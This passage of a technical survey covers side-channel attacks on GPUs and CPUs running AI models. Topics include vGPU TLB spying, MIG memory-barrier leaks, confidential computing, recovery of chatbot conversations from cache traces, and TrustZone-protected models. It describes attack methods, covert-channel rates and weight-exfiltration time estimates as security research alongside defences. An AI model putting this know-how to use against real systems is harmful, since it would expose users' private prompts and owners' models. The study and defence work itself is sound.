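In the attacks on gaming cards, the spy and the victim used the same computer. In February 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang presented *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* at the NDSS security conference. In their attacks, the spy is a cloud customer who rents a virtual machine that happens to share a GPU with the victim's. Their main example was the NVIDIA A10, which Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent offer for sharing between virtual machines.

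NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine its own part of the GPU's memory, and the machines take turns using the rest of the GPU. The last-level TLB is shared across the whole GPU, and its entries remain from one turn to the next. Jin and colleagues used Prime+Probe on this TLB, measuring how many of their own translations the victim had evicted during its turn.

They chose the TLB over the L2 cache because a busy program overwrites it more slowly. The A10's L2 cache holds 6 megabytes of data. Its last-level TLB has 2,048 entries, each of which covered about a megabyte in this attack, or about 2 gigabytes in total. The researchers also found that programs on a vGPU use the same virtual addresses every time they run, which makes the victim's pattern easier to recognise.

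In one test, the attacker identified which of 100 websites a victim was viewing on a virtual desktop. A classifier trained on visits from the attacker's own virtual machine correctly identified an average of 91% of the victim's visits. It recognised 44 sites every time, but two others only 45% of the time. In another test, the attacker detected opponents hiding behind obstacles in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Neither test targeted a neural network, although earlier researchers had used GPU TLBs to tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a victim was running.

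Jin and colleagues call these the first side-channel attacks on virtualized GPUs in cloud settings, which is true only in a narrow sense. *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) had already studied the problem, and Leaky DNN also crossed between virtual machines. The newer attack exploits the hardware of a vGPU service that customers can rent today and doesn't depend on an outdated driver, but it assumes that the attacker already shares the victim's GPU.

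NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep their findings private. It dropped the request on 21 March 2025, after deciding that the issue was not a bug, and said that its newer GPU designs would isolate TLBs better. An update cannot divide the TLB in existing GPUs. NVIDIA could change the vGPU software to clear the TLB after every turn, but each program would then have to look up its translations again, which Jin and colleagues think may be too slow for commercial use. Customers can partly protect themselves by adding random memory accesses to sensitive work.

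### Recognising a model is not extracting it

Kim and colleagues call their attack "model recovery" and describe an attacker who aims to exfiltrate a trained model. But the attacker gets one name from a list of 20. If all 20 are equally likely, that name carries about 4.3 bits of information, far less than the weights of even a small network.

The attacker must also have run every network on the list beforehand. If the victim trains a network of its own design, the classifier will wrongly pick one of the 20. Zhang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their website attack, which they tested only on sites that the classifier had already seen.

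A result from Kim and colleagues suggests why the method would not reveal the weights. The classifier's average F1 score was 94.8% on victims that trained with the same images as the attacker's examples and 94.0% on victims that trained with different ones. Different training images produce different weights, yet the pattern of turns hardly changed. Like the cache traces of earlier attacks, this pattern depends mainly on the architecture.

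Knowing the model's name can still help an attacker in the same ways as knowing an architecture recovered from a CPU's cache. If the model is public, however, its users have more to lose than its owner. LeftoverLocals showed that an attacker can use a public model's weights to reconstruct a private conversation from stolen activations.

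## 2020 to 2026: partitioned GPUs and confidential computing

The attacks on shared GPUs worked because the spy and the victim took turns on the same hardware or competed for it. NVIDIA offers two stronger protections on its data-centre GPUs. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced in 2020, divides a chip into instances so that its users no longer share a cache. Confidential computing, introduced with the Hopper generation in 2022, is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading a customer's data. In 2026 researchers showed that a program in one MIG instance could still detect some activity in another. They could tell which language model a victim was running and how long its answers were, but they learned nothing about the values of its weights.

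### What MIG divides

MIG splits a GPU into up to seven instances, or up to four on some models. Each instance gets its own multiprocessors, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels (Gu, Levine and colleagues, *Behind Bars*, 2026). Programs in different instances run at the same time. The H100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, has 132 multiprocessors, 50 megabytes of L2 cache and 80 gigabytes of memory to divide among instances.

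This isolates more than the CPU cache partitions described earlier, which leave DRAM shared. An observer in one instance shares no cache sets with a victim in another, so it cannot use Prime+Probe to detect the victim's cache accesses. Separate DRAM channels should also prevent the two from competing for a row buffer.

Some parts of the GPU remain shared. Miao and colleagues, among others, detected a victim in another instance through competition for the link to the CPU. This works best when the victim is training a model, or when its model is too big for the GPU's memory and weights have to keep moving in and out. A model that fits in memory hardly uses the link during inference. In 2023 another group found that the first version of MIG, on Ampere GPUs, did not divide the translation lookaside buffer. They used the shared buffer to recognise image networks, but only while the victim was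 loading one. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it fixed this on Hopper.

### What confidential computing encrypts

MIG separates customers from one another, but the operator's hypervisor can still read the GPU's memory unless confidential computing is on.

The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects with AMD SEV or Intel TDX. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the two exchange data through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), describes how a model's weights are loaded. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in the bounce buffer, and the GPU copies them into its own memory and decrypts them. The GPU encrypts its results before sending them back the same way. The hypervisor can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer contains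 only ciphertext.

The encryption combines a secret key with a number that changes for every message, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice. This keeps the repeats that HyperTheft exploited in AMD SEV from occurring on this link. The receiver also keeps its own count and will accept only the next number, so an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again later. Each message carries a tag computed with the key, which lets the receiver detect any alteration.

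Inside the GPU, the weights must be in a form that the multiprocessors can use. In *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023), a joint presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that hardware firewalls protect most of the H100's memory, with one blocking requests from the CPU and another blocking requests from neighbouring GPUs. The multiprocessors cannot write outside the protected region, and the engines that copy data out must encrypt it first. The GPU can therefore compute at full speed on memory that nobody outside should be able to reach.

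Large models need several GPUs. The mode that NVIDIA released for Hopper gives all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but does not encrypt the traffic between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic too.

### How a customer checks the GPU

Encryption offers little protection if the customer sends the key to a fake or tampered GPU. Before releasing any data, the customer can request evidence from the GPU that it is genuine and has not been tampered with, a process called attestation.

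During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. When the GPU starts, it erases its memory and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The customer's software then sends it a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing measurements of its firmware and settings, along with the random number, which shows that the report is new. The customer, or a service run by NVIDIA, checks the signature, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, and compares the measurements with the expected values.

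The report also shows which mode the GPU is in. NVIDIA's developer mode keeps the performance counters on so that programmers can find bottlenecks. A dishonest operator could start the GPU in that mode, but the report would reveal it.

Attestation establishes that the hardware and firmware are the ones NVIDIA intended. It cannot detect a leak that is part of the intended design.

### NVIDIA's position on side channels

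NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as probing the link between CPU and GPU, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Full confidential mode disables the performance counters that Naghibijouybari and colleagues used in their 2018 attacks.

Under the heading of side-channel attacks, however, Nertney writes mostly about the small management computer that technicians use to control a server remotely. An attacker could reach the GPU through that computer without using a timing leak. The claim about caches is in the same white paper's threat chart, which Gu and colleagues cite as NVIDIA's statement that its design mitigates cache attacks.

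The claim is easy to defend when one virtual machine has the whole GPU, because no other customer can run a program on it. If several confidential virtual machines shared a GPU, the claim would depend on how well MIG separates them.

### Why customers cannot yet combine the two

NVIDIA planned to offer that combination from the start. In March 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented a design that would give each of several customers a confidential virtual machine and a confidential MIG instance. They promised "additional hardware protections between MIG partitions preventing memory attacks". The white paper published that July also listed sharing one GPU among several tenants as a use of the H100.

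The software for this has not appeared in any of NVIDIA's later technical documents. Support for a single GPU reached general release in February 2024, and support for several GPUs followed a year later. The August 2025 white paper describes only modes that assign whole GPUs, and states, "The GPUs are not shared among VMs." A user on NVIDIA's developer forum noticed that the multi-tenant case had disappeared and asked whether it still worked, in the thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*. Nobody in the thread had managed to set it up.

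NVIDIA's (2025) operations guide for confidential computing, released that November, lists MIG as unsupported. A reply in another forum thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, reads, "Regardless of advertising, MIG + CC is not currently supported." NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of its confidential containers, a newer way of packaging protected programs, again list only whole GPUs as supported.

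The remark about advertising was fair. On its product page for MIG, NVIDIA tells customers that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support up to seven instances, "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". In practice, customers have to choose between a share of a GPU and confidential computing, so one who relied on that page might rent part of a GPU in the mistaken belief that its operator could not read the weights.

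### How a memory barrier crosses a partition

Gu and colleagues tested whether dividing the L2 cache stops every cache attack. They used an H100 with MIG on and confidential computing off, because the two were not available together.

The first experiments tested whether a program in one instance could evict another instance's cache lines. One program filled every set of its instance's part of the L2 cache, and then a second program in another instance read and wrote large amounts of data. In 1,000 repetitions, the second program never evicted any of the first program's lines. Most of its requests to the GPU driver didn't evict any either. The one exception was when a program on the GPU shut down, which emptied the L2 cache of every instance. Programs shut down too rarely for an attacker to learn much from this.

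The partition therefore worked as NVIDIA designed it to. But the researchers also used NVIDIA's profiler, which counts what the hardware does while a program runs, on a program that only counted in a loop and should have barely used the cache. On its own, the program appeared to make about 2,000 requests to the L2 cache. When a program in another instance kept launching kernels, the number rose to about 43,000. Nearly all of the extra requests were memory barriers.

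A memory barrier forces a processor to finish one set of memory operations before it starts the next. Suppose one thread stores a result and then sets a flag to tell a second thread that the result is ready. Hardware often reorders memory operations for speed, so the second thread might see the flag before the new result and read an old value. A barrier between the two writes prevents this.

Programmers can add barriers to their own code, but the driver also appears to issue them whenever a program launches a kernel, copies or frees memory, or starts or ends. The experiments suggest that each barrier triggers some work in the L2 cache of every instance, including those belonging to other users. When the researchers ran a program that issued barriers directly, the profiler in the other instance recorded the same effect. They could not see inside the hardware, so this explanation is a well-supported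 inference.

The profiler requires special privileges that an attacker normally lacks, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. Kernel launches in one instance made ordinary reads in another 0.6% slower on average, but individual timings varied so much that the slowed and normal ones overlapped. A stricter kind of read, which appears to guarantee the order of operations, gave much steadier timings. These reads slowed by 0.7%, or about 11 cycles out of nearly 1,600, and the slowed and normal timings were clearly separate.

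The attacker only has to run a program in its own instance and time its own reads. It does not need special privileges, and it does not have to share data or a CPU with the victim.

### A covert channel of 1.57 kilobits a second

The researchers built a covert channel to measure how much information could cross the partition. The sender launches kernels to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero, and the receiver times its reads.

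Sending faster leaves less time to measure each bit, so more bits arrive wrong. The researchers therefore report the channel's capacity, which is the rate of correct information that could get through after ideal error correction. If the sender transmits *R* bits a second and a fraction *e* of them arrive wrong, the capacity is

*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

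With no errors, *H* is 0 and the whole rate is useful. With 10% of the bits wrong, *H* is about 0.47, so 53% of the rate is useful. With half of them wrong, *H* is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

The capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits a second. Other users of the GPU reduced it, because the delays caused by their kernel launches cannot be distinguished from those caused by the sender's. The table shows the highest capacity, in kilobits a second, with one or two other programs running.

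| Other programs | 1,000 launches a second | 2,000 launches a second | 3,000 launches a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Two | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The channel kept about half its capacity even in the busiest test. The researchers did not repeat their side-channel attacks with other programs running, so the accuracy figures below apply to a GPU that only the attacker and the victim were using.

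### Recognising a language model

Ordinary AI programs rarely issue barriers themselves, but they launch kernels constantly. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an openly available language model with 1.3 billion weights, launched about 19,000 kernels. A kernel that multiplies large matrices takes longer than one that rescales a list of numbers, so the gaps between launches depend on the model's structure.

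Gu and colleagues recorded these patterns for 20 language models, including small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They made 300 three-second recordings of each model, with varied prompts, and trained a classifier on some of them. The classifier's average F1 score on the recordings not used for training was 94.28%, compared with about 5% for guessing.

As in the earlier attacks on shared GPUs, the classifier can only identify models that the attacker has already run. All 20 models were small, the largest having about 3 billion weights, and all the recordings came from the same machine. An attacker who trained the classifier on one server and used it on another might do worse.

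The researchers point out that even the name of a public model can reveal what the user is doing. For example, the name of a translation model reveals that the user is translating something. Some services also choose a model based on the user's question, so the choice reveals something about the question.

### Counting the words in an answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. Prefill uses long-running kernels, so the launches are spread out and the signal is weak. Decode uses many short kernels and gives a stronger signal, so an observer can see where one stage ends and the other begins.

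An attacker can work out how many tokens the model produced from how long the decode stage lasts. In the tests with GPT-Neo, a 30-token answer took about 1.75 seconds, or nearly 60 milliseconds per token. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

Prompt length was harder to measure because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so a few more add little time. The attacker could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. With Llama 3.2 1B, the prefill stage was too short to reveal much. Together, the prompt and answer lengths hint at the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer is typical of a request for a summary.

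These results assume a batch size of one, so the model answers one request at a time. Busy services usually process many requests together, which would let an observer see when each answer finished but not which prompt it belonged to. The researchers argue that people use MIG mainly for light workloads, where a batch size of one is common. That is plausible, but it also means the attack on answer lengths poses little threat to the large services most people use.

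Some programs leaked more about their inputs. An image-recognition network launched more kernels when it found more objects, so the attacker could tell heavy from light traffic in road-camera pictures, with an F1 score of 83%. Another test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several smaller networks. The attacker could tell 20 known prompts apart with an F1 score of 99%, although all had the same number of tokens. Neither test shows that an attacker could read an unknown prompt.

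### Other GPUs, disclosure and defences

The researchers tested four kinds of GPU.

| GPU | Version of MIG | Barriers affect other instances | Kernel launches cause barriers | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | second | yes | yes | worked |
| A100, A30 | first | yes | no | did not work |

In this respect the newer version of MIG, which NVIDIA designed with confidential computing in mind, leaked more than the older one. On the A100 and A30, which use the older version, a victim would be detectable only if it often copied or freed memory. The researchers tested several drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 and found no difference.

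The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. On 25 July NVIDIA asked them to keep it private for three months, then lifted the embargo on 13 October. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. NVIDIA gave no details of any fix for Hopper, but said Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances better and make the signal harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU. They also told AMD, whose MI300X can be divided similarly, although they had no MI300X to test. AMD investigated and said it would advise its customers to follow existing good practice against side channels.

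Users can protect themselves in two ways. A customer who rents two instances can run the model in one and issue barriers at random in the other to mask the signal, but this makes the second instance unavailable for other work. Issuing the extra barriers from the model's own instance would free the second one, but would slow the model far more than it would disturb the observer. Programmers can also merge many short kernels into a few long ones, which leaves fewer launches to detect. That takes a lot of work, and outsiders cannot rewrite the short kernels in NVIDIA's closed libraries, on which much AI software depends.

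### How long a model would take to leak

The covert channel's capacity makes it possible to work out how long a model's weights would take to cross the partition. GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they come to 20.8 billion bits, and

20,800,000,000 ÷ 1,570 ≈ 13.2 million seconds, or about 153 days.

The same calculation for other secrets shows how much depends on size.

| What the sender transmits | Size in bits | Time at 1.57 kilobits a second |
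|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.16 seconds |
| MobileNetV2, 32 bits per weight | 112 million | 20 hours |
| GPT-Neo, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 5.2 billion | 38 days |
| GPT-Neo, 16 bits per weight | 20.8 billion | 153 days |
| A model with 7 billion weights, 16 bits each | 112 billion | 2.3 years |

These times assume that a malicious program is already running beside the model, can read its weights, and spends all its time sending them. In the busiest noise test, sending GPT-Neo's weights would take about 313 days. Such a program would probably have a faster way to send them, such as the network. A channel this slow would be more useful for stealing the key to an encrypted copy of the model, if the program could read the key and the attacker could obtain the copy.

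During ordinary inference, the program launches kernels in an order set by the model's architecture and the length of the text. Like the cache traces of dense layers, that pattern does not normally depend on the weights' values, so an attacker without an accomplice could not steal the model by watching for 153 days or longer.

In three seconds, a cooperating sender could transmit about 4,700 bits. From a recording of the same length, the classifier extracted only 4.3 bits, enough to identify one of 20 models.

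The figure of 153 days is based on the capacity of one method on one GPU, so it does not set a limit for other side channels. Cho and colleagues' channel out of TrustZone was more than a hundred times as fast, and the channel through shared DRAM was over a thousand times as fast. The speed of an attack such as Spielman and colleagues', which makes the victim's behaviour depend on its weights, is unrelated to memory barriers.

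### Renting a whole GPU or a share of one

An owner can rule out attacks between customers on a GPU by letting nobody else run programs on it, which is called single tenancy. This removes the spy in *Behind Bars* and those in the attacks on time-shared GPUs, whatever hardware those attacks relied on. People who send prompts to a model are not tenants in this sense, because they cannot run their own code on the GPU.

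The main reason to share a GPU is cost, since GPUs are expensive and a small model may leave most of one idle. MIG also performed well on the test that mattered most for weights, since ordinary memory accesses in one instance had no visible effect on the cache of another. The information that leaked was about the user's activity. Someone who runs a public model on harmless data loses little by sharing.

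The case against sharing hardware is that other leaks like this one may exist, and an owner of valuable weights has no good way to check for them. NVIDIA had divided the cache correctly, but the signal crossed through a mechanism that the company's documents barely describe. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside study of the Hopper design, reports that the lack of public specifications makes such systems hard to analyse.

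The choice hardly arises for the largest models, because they fill many whole GPUs. An H100 divided into seven gives each instance about 10 gigabytes of memory, too little for even a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. The trade-off matters more for small specialised models, which a company may have trained at great expense on private data.

Single tenancy alone does not stop the operator from reading the GPU's memory. Confidential computing addresses that threat, and because NVIDIA supports it only on whole GPUs, a customer who chooses it also gets a GPU to itself. The slowdown may be small. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page that covers the new Rubin generation, advertises up to 98% of normal performance, depending on the workload.

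NVIDIA (2025) announced in its August release notes that one server could host several confidential virtual machines, each with its own GPU. Those machines may still share CPU caches and DRAM. The model's weights pass through the CPU on their way to the GPU, and the program that controls the model keeps running on the CPU. A model owner who wants to exclude other customers entirely has to rent or buy the whole server.

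NVIDIA now offers AI companies something close to this. With its "confidential bare-metal" option, a model's owner fully controls, operates and verifies dedicated machines, while the infrastructure provider is outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA also reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing to protect weights on customers' own premises, and that its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's larger models. These are a vendor's accounts of its own products, but they suggest that companies with valuable models favour dedicated and encrypted hardware over small shares of a GPU.

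*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research institute RAND published in 2024, recommends keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems and using confidential computing while a model runs. The principles that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in 2025 likewise put the model inside a trusted execution environment. Neither document settles whether the model should share hardware with other tenants.

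Anthropic also announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Weights are so large that, by the same arithmetic as above, a thief would need weeks or months to send them out under such a limit, which gives the owner a chance to notice. The limit does not protect an encryption key, which is small enough to be sent out in a fraction of a second.

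## 2020 to 2026: language models on ordinary processors and in the secure world of phones

Many people run small language models on their own computers, often because they do not want to send private text to a cloud company. Other programs on the same computer share the processor's caches with the model. Since 2025, researchers have used this sharing to reconstruct users' conversations, but not the models' weights. On phones, a developer who ships a private model has to protect its weights from the phone's owner. Some designs use TrustZone for this but leave side channels to other defences.

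### Why looking up a token reveals it

A language model first turns each token of a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's weights include a table of these embeddings, with one row for each token in its vocabulary.

Mathematically, this step is a multiplication. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the third token is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives

0 × row 1 + 0 × row 2 + 1 × row 3 + 0 × row 4 = row 3

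Multiplying the other rows by zero would waste time, so programs read only row 3. The address they read therefore depends on the token, just as the address of an AES table lookup depends on the key. A program that did the full multiplication would read all four rows for every token, so the addresses would reveal nothing about the token, as with dense arithmetic in other layers.

This lookup can reveal more than an AES lookup does, because each row is much larger than a cache line. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each row is an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which fill 128 cache lines at 16 bits per number. An observer who detects a read from a line inside a row knows which token the model processed.

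The model's answer leaks in the same way as the prompt, because the model looks up each token of its answer when it feeds that token back in to produce the next.

### Reconstructing a conversation

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, observed these lookups with Flush+Reload, which works only on memory that the attacker's and victim's programs can both read. Programs that run local models often map the model file into memory, and the operating system shares one copy among all the programs that open it. The attacker's program therefore needs permission to read the model file but no special privileges, and it never sends the model a request. The attack requires the victim to look up embeddings on the CPU, although a GPU can do the rest of the work.

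The measurements missed some tokens and included others that the model had not processed. The researchers corrected many of these errors using the steady rate at which the model produced tokens. Suppose a model produces a token every 10 milliseconds, and the spy detects reads at 0, 10, 20, 23, 30 and 50 milliseconds. The read at 23 is probably false, and a token is probably missing at 40. The researchers trained a separate language model to remove false tokens and fill gaps based on the timing and the surrounding words.

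Prompts are harder to reconstruct than answers because the model looks up all of a prompt's tokens at nearly the same time. The spy program can detect which tokens a prompt contains but not their order, so it cannot distinguish "A chased B" from "B chased A". A second language model used the reconstructed answer to predict the order.

Gao and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 10 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Phi families. They ran the models on a desktop PC with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The reconstructed answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals when compared character by character, and the reconstructed prompts were 82.7% similar. For prompts of about 200 tokens, similarity fell to between 32% and 34%.

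The paper also gives success rates of 99.1% for answers and 99.9% for prompts, counting any reconstruction close enough in meaning. For prompts, this measure is too lenient to show how much the cache revealed, because the researchers still scored 95.8% in a separate test where they guessed the prompts from the answers alone. Character similarity shows the cache's contribution more clearly. It was 76.2% with cache data on the prompts and 55.2% without it.

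The attack worked on all ten programs the researchers tried when the model ran on a CPU, and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which looked up the embeddings on the GPU.

A program can prevent this attack by loading a private copy of the model. In llama.cpp, that made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the program were running. A data-oblivious program would instead read the whole embedding table for every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is roughly a gigabyte. The slowdown might be tolerable because the processor already reads most of the model's 16 gigabytes for each token, but the paper does not propose this defence.

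### Turning tokens back into text

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (*Detokenization Leaks*, 2026) argue that attacks on embeddings depend on special conditions, because a model that fits in a GPU's memory usually keeps its embedding table there. But the nine programs that leaked in the earlier GPU tests all used default settings, which suggests that these conditions were fairly common in early 2025.

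Their own attack targets the final step, in which the program turns each token's number back into text. This takes another table lookup, which runs on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU. The spy does not need to read the model's data, but it must run on the same physical core as the victim. It must also send the model its own requests beforehand to learn how different tokens affect the cache.

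The signal is weak. The researchers used Prime+Probe on an L1 cache with only 64 sets. If each token touched one set, an observation would provide at most 6 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. When they tried to identify tokens one at a time, less than 1% of their guesses were correct.

The attack works on longer passages because language is predictable. The researchers trained a language model to turn a sequence of ambiguous observations into the most plausible text. An attacker could not fill gaps in a model's weights this way, because weights have no grammar that would make the missing values predictable.

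Weiss and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. Across two collections of conversations, the judge accepted 57% to 93% of full answers, depending on the model and the computer. For these tests, they matched recordings of individual lookups to existing texts. When they attacked a live installation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, the judge accepted only 30% of opening passages, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test.

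The judge was also lenient, accepting a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi.

### Which experts the model used

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights that the program reads depend on the text. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 64 experts, and each layer uses six of them for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so the choice can reveal a great deal about the token.

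Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, inferred these choices on both a CPU and a GPU. While the model writes an answer, it processes one token at a time, so a spy can see which experts handled each token. While the model reads the prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so the spy learns only how many tokens each expert received and has to infer the topic from those totals.

On the CPU, the researchers estimated the totals from how long each expert kept the caches busy. They identified the experts behind each token of the answer by checking which experts' memory pages the operating system had recently brought back into DRAM. On the GPU, they used performance counters to estimate the totals and a translation lookaside buffer to identify the experts for each token.

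Researchers reconstructed 92.8% of the tokens in DeepSeek-V2 Lite's answers on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. They also inferred private details from medical prompts with 99.8% success, but these prompts followed a known template. With free-text prompts, a classifier given exact records of activity in the expert subnetworks named the right illness out of 116 only 57% to 69% of the time.

The results also depended on how well the attacker's training data matched the victim's text. With exact records, a classifier trained on general text recovered 93.6% of the tokens in similar answers, while one trained on medical text recovered only 67.8% of them.

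The CPU attacks assume that the spy and the victim share a core and use the same copy of the model's software library. Ding and colleagues write that reading the GPU's performance counters did not require administrator rights, although NVIDIA had restricted such counters after the 2018 attacks.

Data-oblivious code is a slow defence for a mixture-of-experts model. To hide which experts it chose, the program would have to run all of them and discard most of the results, losing the computation saved by running only a few. A model that normally uses two of 16 experts could take up to eight times as long.

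### GateBleed: a matrix unit that wakes up slowly

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such choices without using the cache. The attack exploits AMX, the matrix unit in Intel's server processors that THOR also targeted. AMX saves power by shutting down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully powered, but up to 20,000 after a long idle period. A spy on the same core can time its own multiplication to infer how recently the victim used the unit.

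The researchers built a transformer with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22, and tried to tell which expert had handled an input.

| Difference between the experts | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

The widely quoted accuracy of 100% therefore applies only to experts of very different sizes. When the experts differed by two layers, the attack did no better than random guessing. It should reveal little about which experts a model such as DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses, because that model's experts are all the same size.

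A second experiment tested membership inference, in which a spy tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The answer could expose a patient whose records a hospital used for training, or help a copyright owner prove that a company had trained a model on a text. The victim was a 24-layer transformer that stopped after layer 12 if its confidence was high enough. Confidence tends to be higher on training examples, so an early stop suggests that the example was in the training data.

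The spy was right 81% of the time. It recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. The attack relies on the early stop, so it would not work in this form on an ordinary language model that runs all its layers for every token.

Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants on its servers. As with THOR, keeping AMX powered on would stop the leak but use more power. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that the operating system could instead reset AMX at every switch between programs. This adds less than 2% to power use and running time if switches are rare, but slows programs by about 30% at 1,000 switches a second.

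### A network split between two worlds

These attacks threaten the person using the model more than the company that owns it. In the attack by Gao and colleagues, the spy program could read the model file, so it already had the weights. A company that wants to keep its weights secret on someone else's device has to encrypt the file and decrypt it where the device's owner can't read it.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) placed part of an image-recognition network in TrustZone's secure world and ran the whole network on the CPU. The development board had only 16 megabytes of secure memory, too little for most complete networks. The normal world ran the first layers and passed their activations to the secure world, which decrypted the remaining layers, ran them and returned the result.

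The researchers wanted to stop membership inference, not theft of the whole network, so they protected the last layers, which reveal the most about the training data. Hiding just the last layer reduced the attacker to guessing and added about 3% to CPU time. The paper's headline overhead of up to 10% with the secure memory full applies to training. But a single inference could take up to ten times as much CPU time, mainly because the program had to start the secure application and allocate its memory.

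The layers in the normal world can still be copied, so this design gives little protection to a company whose main concern is its weights. Mo and colleagues also assume that the secure world keeps its data confidential. They do not mention side channels in their threat model, although they say elsewhere that the secure world hides its memory use and running time because this information could help a side-channel attacker.

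### A whole language model in the secure world

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put an entire language model in the secure world. They built the system on a small Arm board with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component designed for neural network arithmetic. One of their test models, Llama 3 8B, takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight.

Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave too little for other apps, since even the best-equipped phones have no more than 24 gigabytes. TZ-LLM therefore takes memory from the normal world when the user sends a prompt and returns it later. In a simple version of this scheme, the system had to free a contiguous block of memory, read the encrypted weights from flash storage and decrypt them, which delayed the first word of an answer by 11.6 seconds.

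TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by preparing later layers while the earlier ones run. It can do this because a dense model uses its weights in the same order whatever the text. For a mixture-of-experts model, TZ-LLM loads every expert, including those the model does not use.

The NPU posed another problem because ordinary apps need it too, and its driver has about 60,000 lines of code, more than three times as many as the secure operating system. But without the NPU, the board took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, 12.5 times as long as with it.

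Earlier TrustZone designs handled such accelerators less flexibly. According to Wang and colleagues, StrongBox let both worlds use a GPU but reserved a fixed area of secure memory, while SecDeep limited what ordinary apps could do by giving accelerators to the secure world permanently.

TZ-LLM leaves most of the NPU driver in the normal world and puts only about 1,000 lines in the secure world. The normal-world driver decides when each job runs. When a secure job's turn comes, the secure driver blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU. It then waits for any running job to finish before giving the NPU access to the model's memory. When the secure job is done, the secure driver removes that access and returns the NPU to the normal world.

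TZ-LLM's protection increased the average time to the first token by 5% to 28% and slowed generation of later tokens by 1% to 5%, compared with a model in the normal world that used the same loading technique.

TZ-LLM's threat model covers an attacker who controls Android or another normal-world system and wants the weights, the activations or other stored intermediate values. It explicitly excludes side channels, as does the threat model of Vandenberghe and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues consider them a separate problem with separate defences. TZ-LLM also protects the model's architecture less than its weights, because the normal world schedules the NPU jobs and can see how many there are and how long each lasts.

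### Weights in disguise

Other designs keep most of a model outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), but in a disguised form, so that a fast, untrusted GPU can do most of the arithmetic. In TransLinkGuard, a system of this kind for language models, the developer shuffles the weights into a secret order. The GPU's results are correct only if the activations are in a matching order, which is stored only in the TEE.

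The GPU handles the activations both before and after the TEE shuffles them, so an attacker could compare the two versions to discover the order. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise before it shuffles the activations. If *a* stands for the activations, *m* for the noise and *W* for the weights, the TEE recovers the right answer by subtracting the effect of the noise (the shuffling cancels out and is left out here):

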